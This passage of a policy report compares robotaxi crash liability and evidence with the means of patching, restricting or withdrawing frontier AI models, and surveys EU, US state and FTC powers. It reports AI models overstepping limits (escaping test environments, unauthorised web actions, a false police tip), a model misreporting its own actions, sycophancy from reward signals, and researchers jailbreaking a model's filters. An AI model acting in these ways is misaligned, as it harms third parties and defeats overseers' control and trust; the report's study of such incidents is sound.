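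The operator was therefore the only one convicted, although the NTSB found that Uber's failings had also contributed to the crash. The board published its findings eight months after prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but having them earlier might not have changed that decision. A prosecutor has to prove a specific crime, and an inadequate safety culture may consist of many decisions by different people, none of which is criminal by itself.

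### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot along a rural road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph there, but he had pressed the accelerator and was doing 62. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

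McGee told the police that he had looked down and run the stop sign. But according to the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, yet it did not brake or give an audible warning. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the crash, with only a visual alert.

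Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla over the design of Autopilot. Florida law offers two tests for a design defect. A product fails the consumer-expectation test if, when used in a foreseeable way, it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. It fails the risk-utility test if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and not using that design made the product unreasonably unsafe. The plaintiffs also had to show that the defect was a substantial cause of the crash, but not that it was the only or main cause.

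Their experts criticised Tesla for letting drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers, was only for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee switch it on on other roads. General Motors already restricted its Super Cruise system to suitable roads.

The experts also argued that Tesla did too little about inattentive drivers. In three months, Autopilot had locked McGee out 23 times for ignoring warnings, each time recording a "strikeout". He often got round the lockouts by pulling over, putting the car in park and setting off again with Autopilot on. One expert said a week-long ban after three strikeouts would have prevented the crash. Tesla introduced a similar ban in its December 2023 recall, more than four years after the crash.

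Tesla replied that McGee knew he was responsible for watching the road, and that people drop phones and run that stop sign without Autopilot. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a warning that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. Tesla also said its emergency braking was designed for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone even without Autopilot.

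The judge let the design claim go to trial. McGee had testified that he expected the car to avoid the crash, and the judge found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot had made him complacent. The NTSB had identified the same problem in Tempe. But Uber employed its operator and could have supervised her, whereas Tesla could influence McGee only through the car's design and what the company told him.

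### The crash data Tesla couldn't find

After a crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a "snapshot", a package of data that can show what Autopilot detected and did. The plaintiffs began asking for crash data in May 2023. Tesla said it had searched its servers and that the car had apparently never sent the snapshot.

In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla then admitted that it had had the data all along.

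The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data and trying to delete it, and asked the judge to rule against the company without a trial or at least to declare Autopilot defective. She refused. In her *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), she found that Tesla had been negligent but was not persuaded that it had acted deliberately. She ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of obtaining and analysing the data, which they had received in time for the trial.

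The data mattered because McGee hadn't been looking and could not say what the car had detected. Without the snapshot, the plaintiffs could have shown that the car failed to stop, but Tesla could more easily have argued that the car could not have given a useful warning.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Compensatory damages totaled $129 million, according to Fortune (2025), and Tesla's share was about $43 million.

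The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to $243 million. To win punitive damages, the plaintiffs had to show more than a defect. According to Hanson Bridgett (2025), the jury's instructions on gross negligence described conduct so reckless that it amounted to conscious disregard for people's lives or safety. So the jury could hold McGee, the driver, mainly responsible for the crash and still punish Tesla for how it had designed and sold Autopilot.

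Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer and that McGee had settled separately. Tesla and the plaintiffs disagreed about a pre-trial agreement that capped punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages. Tesla calculated the cap from its own $43 million share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce its total to $172 million, according to Michigan Public (2025). The plaintiffs calculated it from the full $129 million, which would not reduce the award.

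The judge refused to overturn the verdict in a decision made public on 20 February 2026. She said the trial evidence "more than supported" it, Carrier Management reported. Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the case as pending. The Chamber argues that the verdict would expand product liability law by requiring carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also filed a brief supporting Tesla. Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages, according to Electrek.

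One verdict doesn't show how other juries will decide. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides Leon and Angulo, by contrast, had never chosen to use Autopilot, which made it harder for Tesla to blame the people suing it.

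Many cases never reach a jury. In September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a 2023 California crash in which a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports the terms are confidential. The family may have received a large payment, but the case produced no public finding on whether Autopilot was defective.

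### Would an attentive human have hit the child?

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica, California. The child's injuries were minor. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to less than 6 mph before contact, and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

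Waymo's claim is counterfactual evidence, an estimate of what would have happened if a person had been driving. Waymo researchers have published a model suited to such estimates, called NIEON, which represents a driver who is "non-impaired" with "eyes always on the conflict". It estimates how soon such a driver would react to a surprising event and how they would then brake or steer. The comparison is demanding in one respect, because real drivers are sometimes tired, drunk or looking at a phone.

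If both drivers braked equally hard, at about 7 metres per second squared, one would have to start braking about 0.3 seconds earlier to hit the child at 6 mph instead of 14 mph. A computer could plausibly react that much faster than a person.

But "in the same situation" presumably means that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. In its opening file on the crash, *ODI Resume* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car should have been more cautious before the child appeared. The crash happened within two blocks of an elementary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA is also examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, whether they obey speed limits there, and what the car did after the collision.

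The approach speed makes a large difference. If a car brakes with constant force over a fixed distance, the square of its speed falls by a fixed amount:

(impact speed)² = (approach speed)² − constant

With Waymo's figures in miles per hour, the constant is 17² − 6² = 253 for its car and 17² − 14² = 93 for the modelled human. The table shows what would have happened if each had approached more slowly but started braking at the same point.

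| Approach speed | Waymo car's impact speed | Modelled human's impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 11 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops in time | 7 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops in time | 3 mph |
| 9 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

By this estimate, the Waymo car would have missed the child if it had been going just over 1 mph slower, and so would a human driver who had slowed to 9 mph. The table probably understates the benefit of slowing down, because a slower car travels less distance before it starts to brake. But the table also leaves out the child's movement, and Waymo's speeds are rounded, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

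Waymo's claim is therefore good evidence that its car reacted quickly, but weak evidence about whether the car was going too fast. A careful parent who saw the children and double-parked vehicles might have slowed to a crawl, while another driver might have gone past at 25 mph. A fuller analysis would model the whole approach to the school, using the speeds that careful drivers choose there. This would be harder than modelling the final second, because people disagree about how much caution is reasonable.

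### Tickets for cars without drivers

A traffic violation is usually simpler to establish, because an officer only has to decide whether the car broke a rule. But police normally ticket the driver, and a robotaxi has no driver. In California, the manufacturer receives a notice of noncompliance instead.

The notice must state the alleged violation, the licence plate, and the date, time and place. It must also confirm that the automated system was engaged, so that the company isn't held responsible for a human's driving. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, and can mark it as urgent if the car's driving suggested a clear potential danger of injury.

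The California State Assembly paper gives 1 January 2026 as the date this began, but the DMV and the law firm Covington give 1 July. The July date is more likely to be right, since the DMV didn't finalise the rules until 28 April.

A notice is only an allegation and carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver who keeps breaking traffic laws can face fines and eventually lose their licence. When a robotaxi company receives a notice, the DMV can ask for video of the stop and data on the car's speed, braking and steering commands. These records could be more useful than a small fine, because they might show whether the car missed a stop sign or detected it and drove on. Driving on after detecting the sign would suggest a problem that other cars running the same software might share.

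### Who held the evidence?

The logs were essential in Tempe and Key Largo because they showed what the cars had detected. A bystander's video could have shown Uber's car hitting Herzberg, but not that its software had repeatedly reclassified her and then delayed braking.

Video can also mislead. In the recordings from Uber's car, Herzberg appears out of the dark only about two seconds before impact, which makes the crash look almost unavoidable. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car at the site could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away. Video from outside the car is better for showing that something happened at all, as when cameras on Austin's school buses recorded Waymo's cars passing while the buses were stopped.

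Testimony was less reliable when the witness had something to lose. Uber's operator told investigators that her personal phone was in her bag and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. But the tablet's data showed she hadn't touched it, and the streaming company's records showed her account had been playing a show throughout the trip. McGee's admission that he had looked down was more credible because it counted against him.

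The companies controlled most of the important evidence. Uber gave the NTSB comprehensive data, but Cruise left out the dragging when it briefed regulators, and Tesla failed to find its own snapshot for more than a year. Outsiders could correct these accounts only when someone else had a copy or another record, as in the Benavides case, where the Florida Highway Patrol had kept the car's computers. A robotaxi company normally owns both the car and the servers, so there may be no independent copy of the logs after a crash unless the police seize the car or a regulator demands the data before anyone deletes it.

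## What can already be done to withdraw or patch a frontier model?

The developer of a hosted model can change or withdraw it within hours of noticing a problem, even though establishing fault can take years. Since 2025 developers have patched, restricted, rolled back and withdrawn models, nearly always by choice. The European Commission can now demand that a developer withdraw a model, but the newest US state laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

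### Seven measures for a hosted model

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) set out the first full framework for correcting a model after its release, when very little had been published on the subject. It draws on how cybersecurity teams respond to attacks, and proposes limits on a model's users, abilities and uses, with shutdown as the last resort. The table lists measures roughly from mildest to most severe, with separate rows for changing a model's instructions and returning to an earlier version, both of which developers have relied on since.

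| Measure | What the developer changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | A separate program blocks dangerous requests or answers | Users can rephrase a request until something gets through |
| Changed instructions | The system prompt, a text the model receives before each conversation | The model may follow it unevenly, and new wording can cause new faults |
| Retraining | The model's parameters, through further training | It takes longer and can spoil behaviour that was fine |
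| Removal of a tool | The model's access to a web browser, for example | Harmless tasks lose the tool too |
| Limits on users | Who may use the model, and how much | It doesn't help if ordinary use is the problem |
| Return to an earlier version | The whole model | Older faults come back |
| Full shutdown | Everyone's access | Products that depend on the model stop working |

A developer can add a filter quickly because the model doesn't have to change, but people can keep trying to get around it. If a filter stops 99% of attempts to get a dangerous answer, and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Filters therefore work better when combined with limits on users, such as blocking accounts that keep triggering them.

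Retraining changes the model more deeply but may not remove a capability. O'Brien and colleagues note that training on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous answers without directly removing the capability to produce them, so an unusual prompt may still bring it out.

Companies shut down faulty models even before the current AI boom. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. Almost nobody depended on either model. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate much longer once other businesses have built products on a model, especially if a competitor is ready to take those customers. They recommend that developers decide in advance what would trigger each measure, reserve the right to restrict access in their contracts, and arrange a fallback for customers with safety-critical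 work.

Developers have since built much of the monitoring that this requires. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes several layers. Fast filters check requests and answers as they pass, slower programs re-examine the suspicious ones, and others search past records for patterns. But automated checks still miss many incidents. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. The field also has no widely adopted system for collecting reports of near misses.

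### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traced the fault to the model's training. During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score a model's answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check.

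OpenAI had tested the update before launching it. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead with the launch.

A larger trial probably wouldn't have helped. A staged release exposes faults that users complain about, like the false braking in Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta 10.3, but flattery scores well in a trial that mainly measures what users like. OpenAI needed to measure something else or trust its testers more.

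By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable, so some people had the faulty model for up to five days. Changing the prompt first was sensible because it limited the damage while OpenAI carried out the slower, more reliable repair.

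OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, so the restored version was better understood but not necessarily free of the problem. The company promised to test for sycophancy, to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a release even when its metrics are good, and sometimes to let volunteers try a version first. No regulator had asked for these measures or had to approve the next update.

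### When users want a model back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, some because they had built their work habits around the old model and others because they had grown attached to it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the next day to bring it back, and within about a week paying subscribers could choose it again. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

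OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August to simplify its product, not because of a safety finding. The protest showed that ordinary users may resist a withdrawal, whereas the 2023 framework had mostly expected resistance from business customers. An agreeable, encouraging model may be especially hard to take away, because the trait that worries its developer is part of what its users value. If OpenAI had found a serious danger in GPT-4o that summer, it would have faced the same demands to bring it back.

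### Grok's sixteen hours

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI deleted posts, stopped Grok from replying in text, and worked on its instructions.

Four days later xAI apologised and said an update had brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. According to xAI, these told Grok not to worry about offending people who were "politically correct" and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, so it echoed extremist users. The company said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. It removed the old code and published the new instructions.

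If that account is right, xAI chose the right repair. Retraining would have been slow and would have left the faulty instructions in place. But xAI had already had a similar problem in May 2025, when it blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions for posts about "white genocide" in South Africa and promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring. The July fault got in by another route less than two months later, and it ran for most of a day despite the monitoring.

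### Holding a model back

A developer avoids most of the disruption of withdrawing a model if it never releases the model widely. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, these organisations used the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Restricting access this way is the framework's "allowlist", applied before release instead of after an incident.

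Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, while its practical gain in finding them was less clear. If so, restricting the model gave defenders roughly seven months before ordinary progress would produce similar models elsewhere, some perhaps with open weights. Only about two months into that period, Anthropic offered the public a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model launched on 9 June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The safety of that release depends on how well the safeguards recognise dangerous requests.

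OpenAI went further in September 2026 and decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Tests had found that it could act beyond a user's instructions and then fail to report accurately what it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Inaccurate reports would also have made any later incident harder to investigate. Because no customer had the model yet, OpenAI could withhold it without breaking products or having to placate users.

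### Anthropic cuts off the live internet

Withholding a model from release doesn't prevent accidents during testing. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. It had switched off their safeguards against hacking to measure what they could do. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models reached the internet because of a misconfiguration in a test environment run by an outside firm. Five days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

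Anthropic paused some training, outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

On 9 October, Anthropic reported more cases in which Claude had submitted real forms and worked around website restrictions during tests and internal use (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, in July, an older model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.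 IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) links the disclosure to a White House directive that AI companies secure their systems.

Removing the tool was the right kind of measure for this fault. Without an internet connection, Claude could not submit a form to a police department during a test, and Anthropic didn't first need to understand why it had worked around restrictions. But the suspension did not cover internal use, where some of the actions had occurred. Tests on an imitation of the web also may not show how a model behaves on the real one, so Anthropic will eventually have to choose between less realistic tests and a connection with much tighter controls.

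### Why nobody can call back released weights

All these measures depend on the developer controlling the model, and developers lose that control over open-weight models once people download them. Anyone with a copy can run it without the filter, write new instructions and train the model further, which can remove its learned refusals. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-weight models from their framework because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" on them.

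In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Someone posted them publicly about a week later. Meta asked websites to take them down, but it could not retrieve the copies people had already made. Governments have the same difficulty. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. The order affected DeepSeek's chatbot, but people in Italy could go on running their own copies of R1.

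Developers and governments can still make a dangerous open model less accessible. Websites that distribute models can delete it, and cloud companies can refuse to run it for customers. That will stop many casual users, who lack the hardware to run a large model themselves, but not a well-funded criminal group. The developer can also publish a corrected version and warn the people most likely to be attacked so that they can improve their defences.

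The developer has far better options before release than after it. It can leave dangerous material out of the training data. It can also offer a hosted version for some months and release the weights only if no serious problems emerge. It should also test the model with its safety training removed, since some users will remove it.

Open weights can weaken control over hosted models too. In one of the framework's hypothetical cases, people use a leaked model to find prompts that get past the filters on a stronger hosted model. The company can't fix the filters fast enough and has to withdraw the hosted model.

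### Which laws can stop a model?

Most new AI laws give officials information about a model but no power over whether it stays available.

| Law or authority | What it mainly requires | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk assessment, incident reports and answers to the Commission's questions | Yes: the Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fine a company that refuses |
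| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework and incident reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework and faster incident reports | No |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with independent audits from 2028 | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Fair and honest treatment of consumers | Yes, in some cases: its orders have made companies delete models |
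| Italy's data protection authority | Lawful use of personal data | Yes, within Italy, if the service breaks data protection law |

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The AI Act covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, with extra duties for the most advanced ones. *Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

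"Recall" has a stronger meaning in the EU AI Act than in US car law, where a recalled vehicle usually stays in service. The Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it back from those who use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. Withdrawal only keeps a system from reaching new customers. A developer could do both with a hosted model by switching it off in Europe. If the model is open-weight, the developer could stop distributing the files but could not disable copies that people had already downloaded.

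The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU. Article 93 does not require this for a withdrawal, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A court would presumably still expect strong evidence before upholding a withdrawal.

Fines make requests under Article 93 hard to refuse. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. The percentage is the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million. But the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel the fine. A company willing to risk a fine could keep its model on the market in the meantime.

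The two sides may well settle before then. The Commission can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer and make the commitments the developer offers legally binding. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition cases in which companies avoid a formal finding against them by promising to change their behaviour.

### How the EU has used its powers so far

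These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the time, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The European Commission calls informal technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for when talks are not enough.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, in answer to a question about incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman reminded developers that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before.

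In one of those incidents, an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their summer incidents after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since.

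By 6 December, the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to a spokesperson's statement quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Formal investigations could open in December or January.

The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents this as a test of whether the law covers models that escape. The Commission could reply that the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, though a test that reached outside computers by accident may not fit that description. It could also argue that the developers assessed the risks of their internal research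 badly. Even if the Commission wins, taking a model off the market does little about one that its developer is still testing in private.

In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urge the Commission to use all its powers, up to removing models from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The second request is probably more urgent because the evaluation unit is so small. The Commission can hardly justify a withdrawal, or judge whether a repaired model may return, if it has to rely on the developer's own tests.

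### California, New York and Illinois

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down the models it covered. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommended transparency and a system for reporting harm after release. They argued that existing authorities could often act on these reports without new AI-specific powers.

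SB 53, in force since January 2026, follows much of that advice. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and the law protects employees who report dangers. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list what counts:

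- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

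Only the last of these can apply before anyone has been harmed. The definition would probably not cover the three intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July, because they caused no known injury and, by the company's account, Claude got onto the internet through a misconfiguration, not by deceiving anyone. GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's posts would not have qualified either. California would therefore have learned of these incidents from the companies' announcements and the press, as the public did.

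The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which excludes capable models trained with less. Bommasani and colleagues accept that such thresholds are often imperfect and advise governments to keep adjusting them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses California's definition of an incident. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report one, and a first violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final act dropped that ban, which was the provision closest to a power to stop a model.

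Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor may find that a company has ignored its own safety framework, a failure that might never appear in an incident report. That finding would put pressure on the company to change, but the audit would not take the model out of service.

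### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies destroy models under a general consumer protection law. A 2021 settlement required the photo app company Everalbum to delete face recognition models it had developed with users' photos without properly obtaining their consent, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to delete algorithms built on data it had collected from children without their parents' permission.

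The FTC reasoned that a company should not keep the benefit of data it had no right to use. Deleting only the photos would have left Everalbum with a model trained on them.

The FTC's case against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, was more about how the system behaved. Rite Aid's face recognition wrongly identified thousands of customers as suspected shoplifters or troublemakers. Under a December 2023 settlement, the company had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and could not use face recognition for surveillance in its shops for five years. Rite Aid had already stopped using the system in 2020, so the order punished the company and kept it from bringing the system back, but came more than three years too late to protect the customers.

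None of these companies had built a frontier model. Such a model is trained on a huge mix of sources, so deleting it because of one unlawful dataset would also destroy everything it had learned from the rest. The developer would therefore fight a deletion order harder than Everalbum did, and a court might prefer a narrower remedy.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority acted much faster. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data immediately, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, told people too little about how it used their data, and did not check users' ages. It also cited false statements about people in ChatGPT's answers and a recent leak of users' data.

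On 11 April it published its conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to:

- explain how it used personal data, and on what legal basis
- let people object to the use of their data for training
- let people have false information about them corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible
- ask users to confirm their age, and later introduce a proper age check
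- run a public information campaign

The authority allowed ChatGPT to return on 28 April, four weeks after the block, because OpenAI had made some changes and promised others. The age check and the campaign were still to come.

The order worked quickly because it was specific and OpenAI wanted to return to the Italian market. But its conditions mostly concerned notices, forms and users' rights. The authority accepted that OpenAI might be unable to correct what the model had learned about a person, and did not require OpenAI to reduce the model's false statements before returning.

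*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two working days after Italy blocked ChatGPT, then recovered. Over the same period, more people in Italy used tools that hide a user's location. Others could switch to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model but stayed available because the order applied to OpenAI's service and not to the model wherever it ran.

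## Where does the comparison between cars and AI models hold, and where does it fail?

The closest parallel so far to California's suspension of Cruise came in June 2026, when the US government forced a frontier model off the market because it might be dangerous. Italy also blocked ChatGPT, but mainly over its handling of personal data.

On 12 June, three days after the launch of Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from it. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given only to selected cybersecurity partners. The department's letter gave no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

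The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and prompted the model to identify software weaknesses and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company trained a new filter that blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases, and government researchers tested the filter. On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

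### Where the comparison holds

Every robotaxi in a fleet runs the same software, which is why a second Waymo car hit the same towed truck as the first. All users of a hosted model also share the same parameters, and a prompt that defeats the filters for one person will often work for another. But businesses combine a model with different instructions and tools, so a fault may appear in one product but not another. Models from different companies can also share a weakness. In Anthropic's own tests, every model it tried, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack demonstration as Fable 5. If those tests are right, suspending Fable 5 did very little to reduce that danger.

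A developer can patch a hosted model at least as quickly as Waymo can update its cars. Repairing what an agent has already done is harder. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) notes that some effects on outside systems can't be reversed, and recommends stricter controls on actions with such effects before a new version goes live. Some agents also keep memories between sessions, so a restored older version may act on notes that the faulty one left behind. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore treats a rollback as only partial until stored data and any connected agents have passed their own tests. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had a way to undo outside effects.

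AI developers hold much of the evidence about their incidents, as Cruise did when it left out of its briefings that its car had dragged a pedestrian. But Waymo owns the car, the servers and the logs, while evidence of an AI model's failure may be spread among a cloud company, the business that built the product and the website an agent visited. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can see all of it, and privacy limits how much anyone should record. This makes an incident harder to reconstruct, but it may also make it harder to hide, because the website's owner has separate records.

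Waymo's school bus violations continued after its update had reached every car, and a patch to an AI model can fail in the same way. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) uses cars to argue that tests of AI models offer false assurance. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed, because engineers understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI models, so a good test result doesn't guarantee safe behaviour in daily use. This is a sound objection to comparing AI models with the physical parts of a car, but driving software has much the same problem, so its record is a better guide to AI models than crash tests are.

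### Where it breaks down

People try to fool AI models and share the methods that work, whereas a school bus isn't designed to fool a car. Car regulators have met a milder version of this problem, since drivers such as George McGee got round Autopilot's lockouts, but McGee gained nothing by finding a rare failure. An attacker does benefit from finding one, and will drop the prompts that fail and reuse the one that succeeds. This undermines the rule of three, because 3,000 blocked attacks don't show that attackers will succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts. Anthropic's 99% figure likewise covers only the technique that Amazon found.

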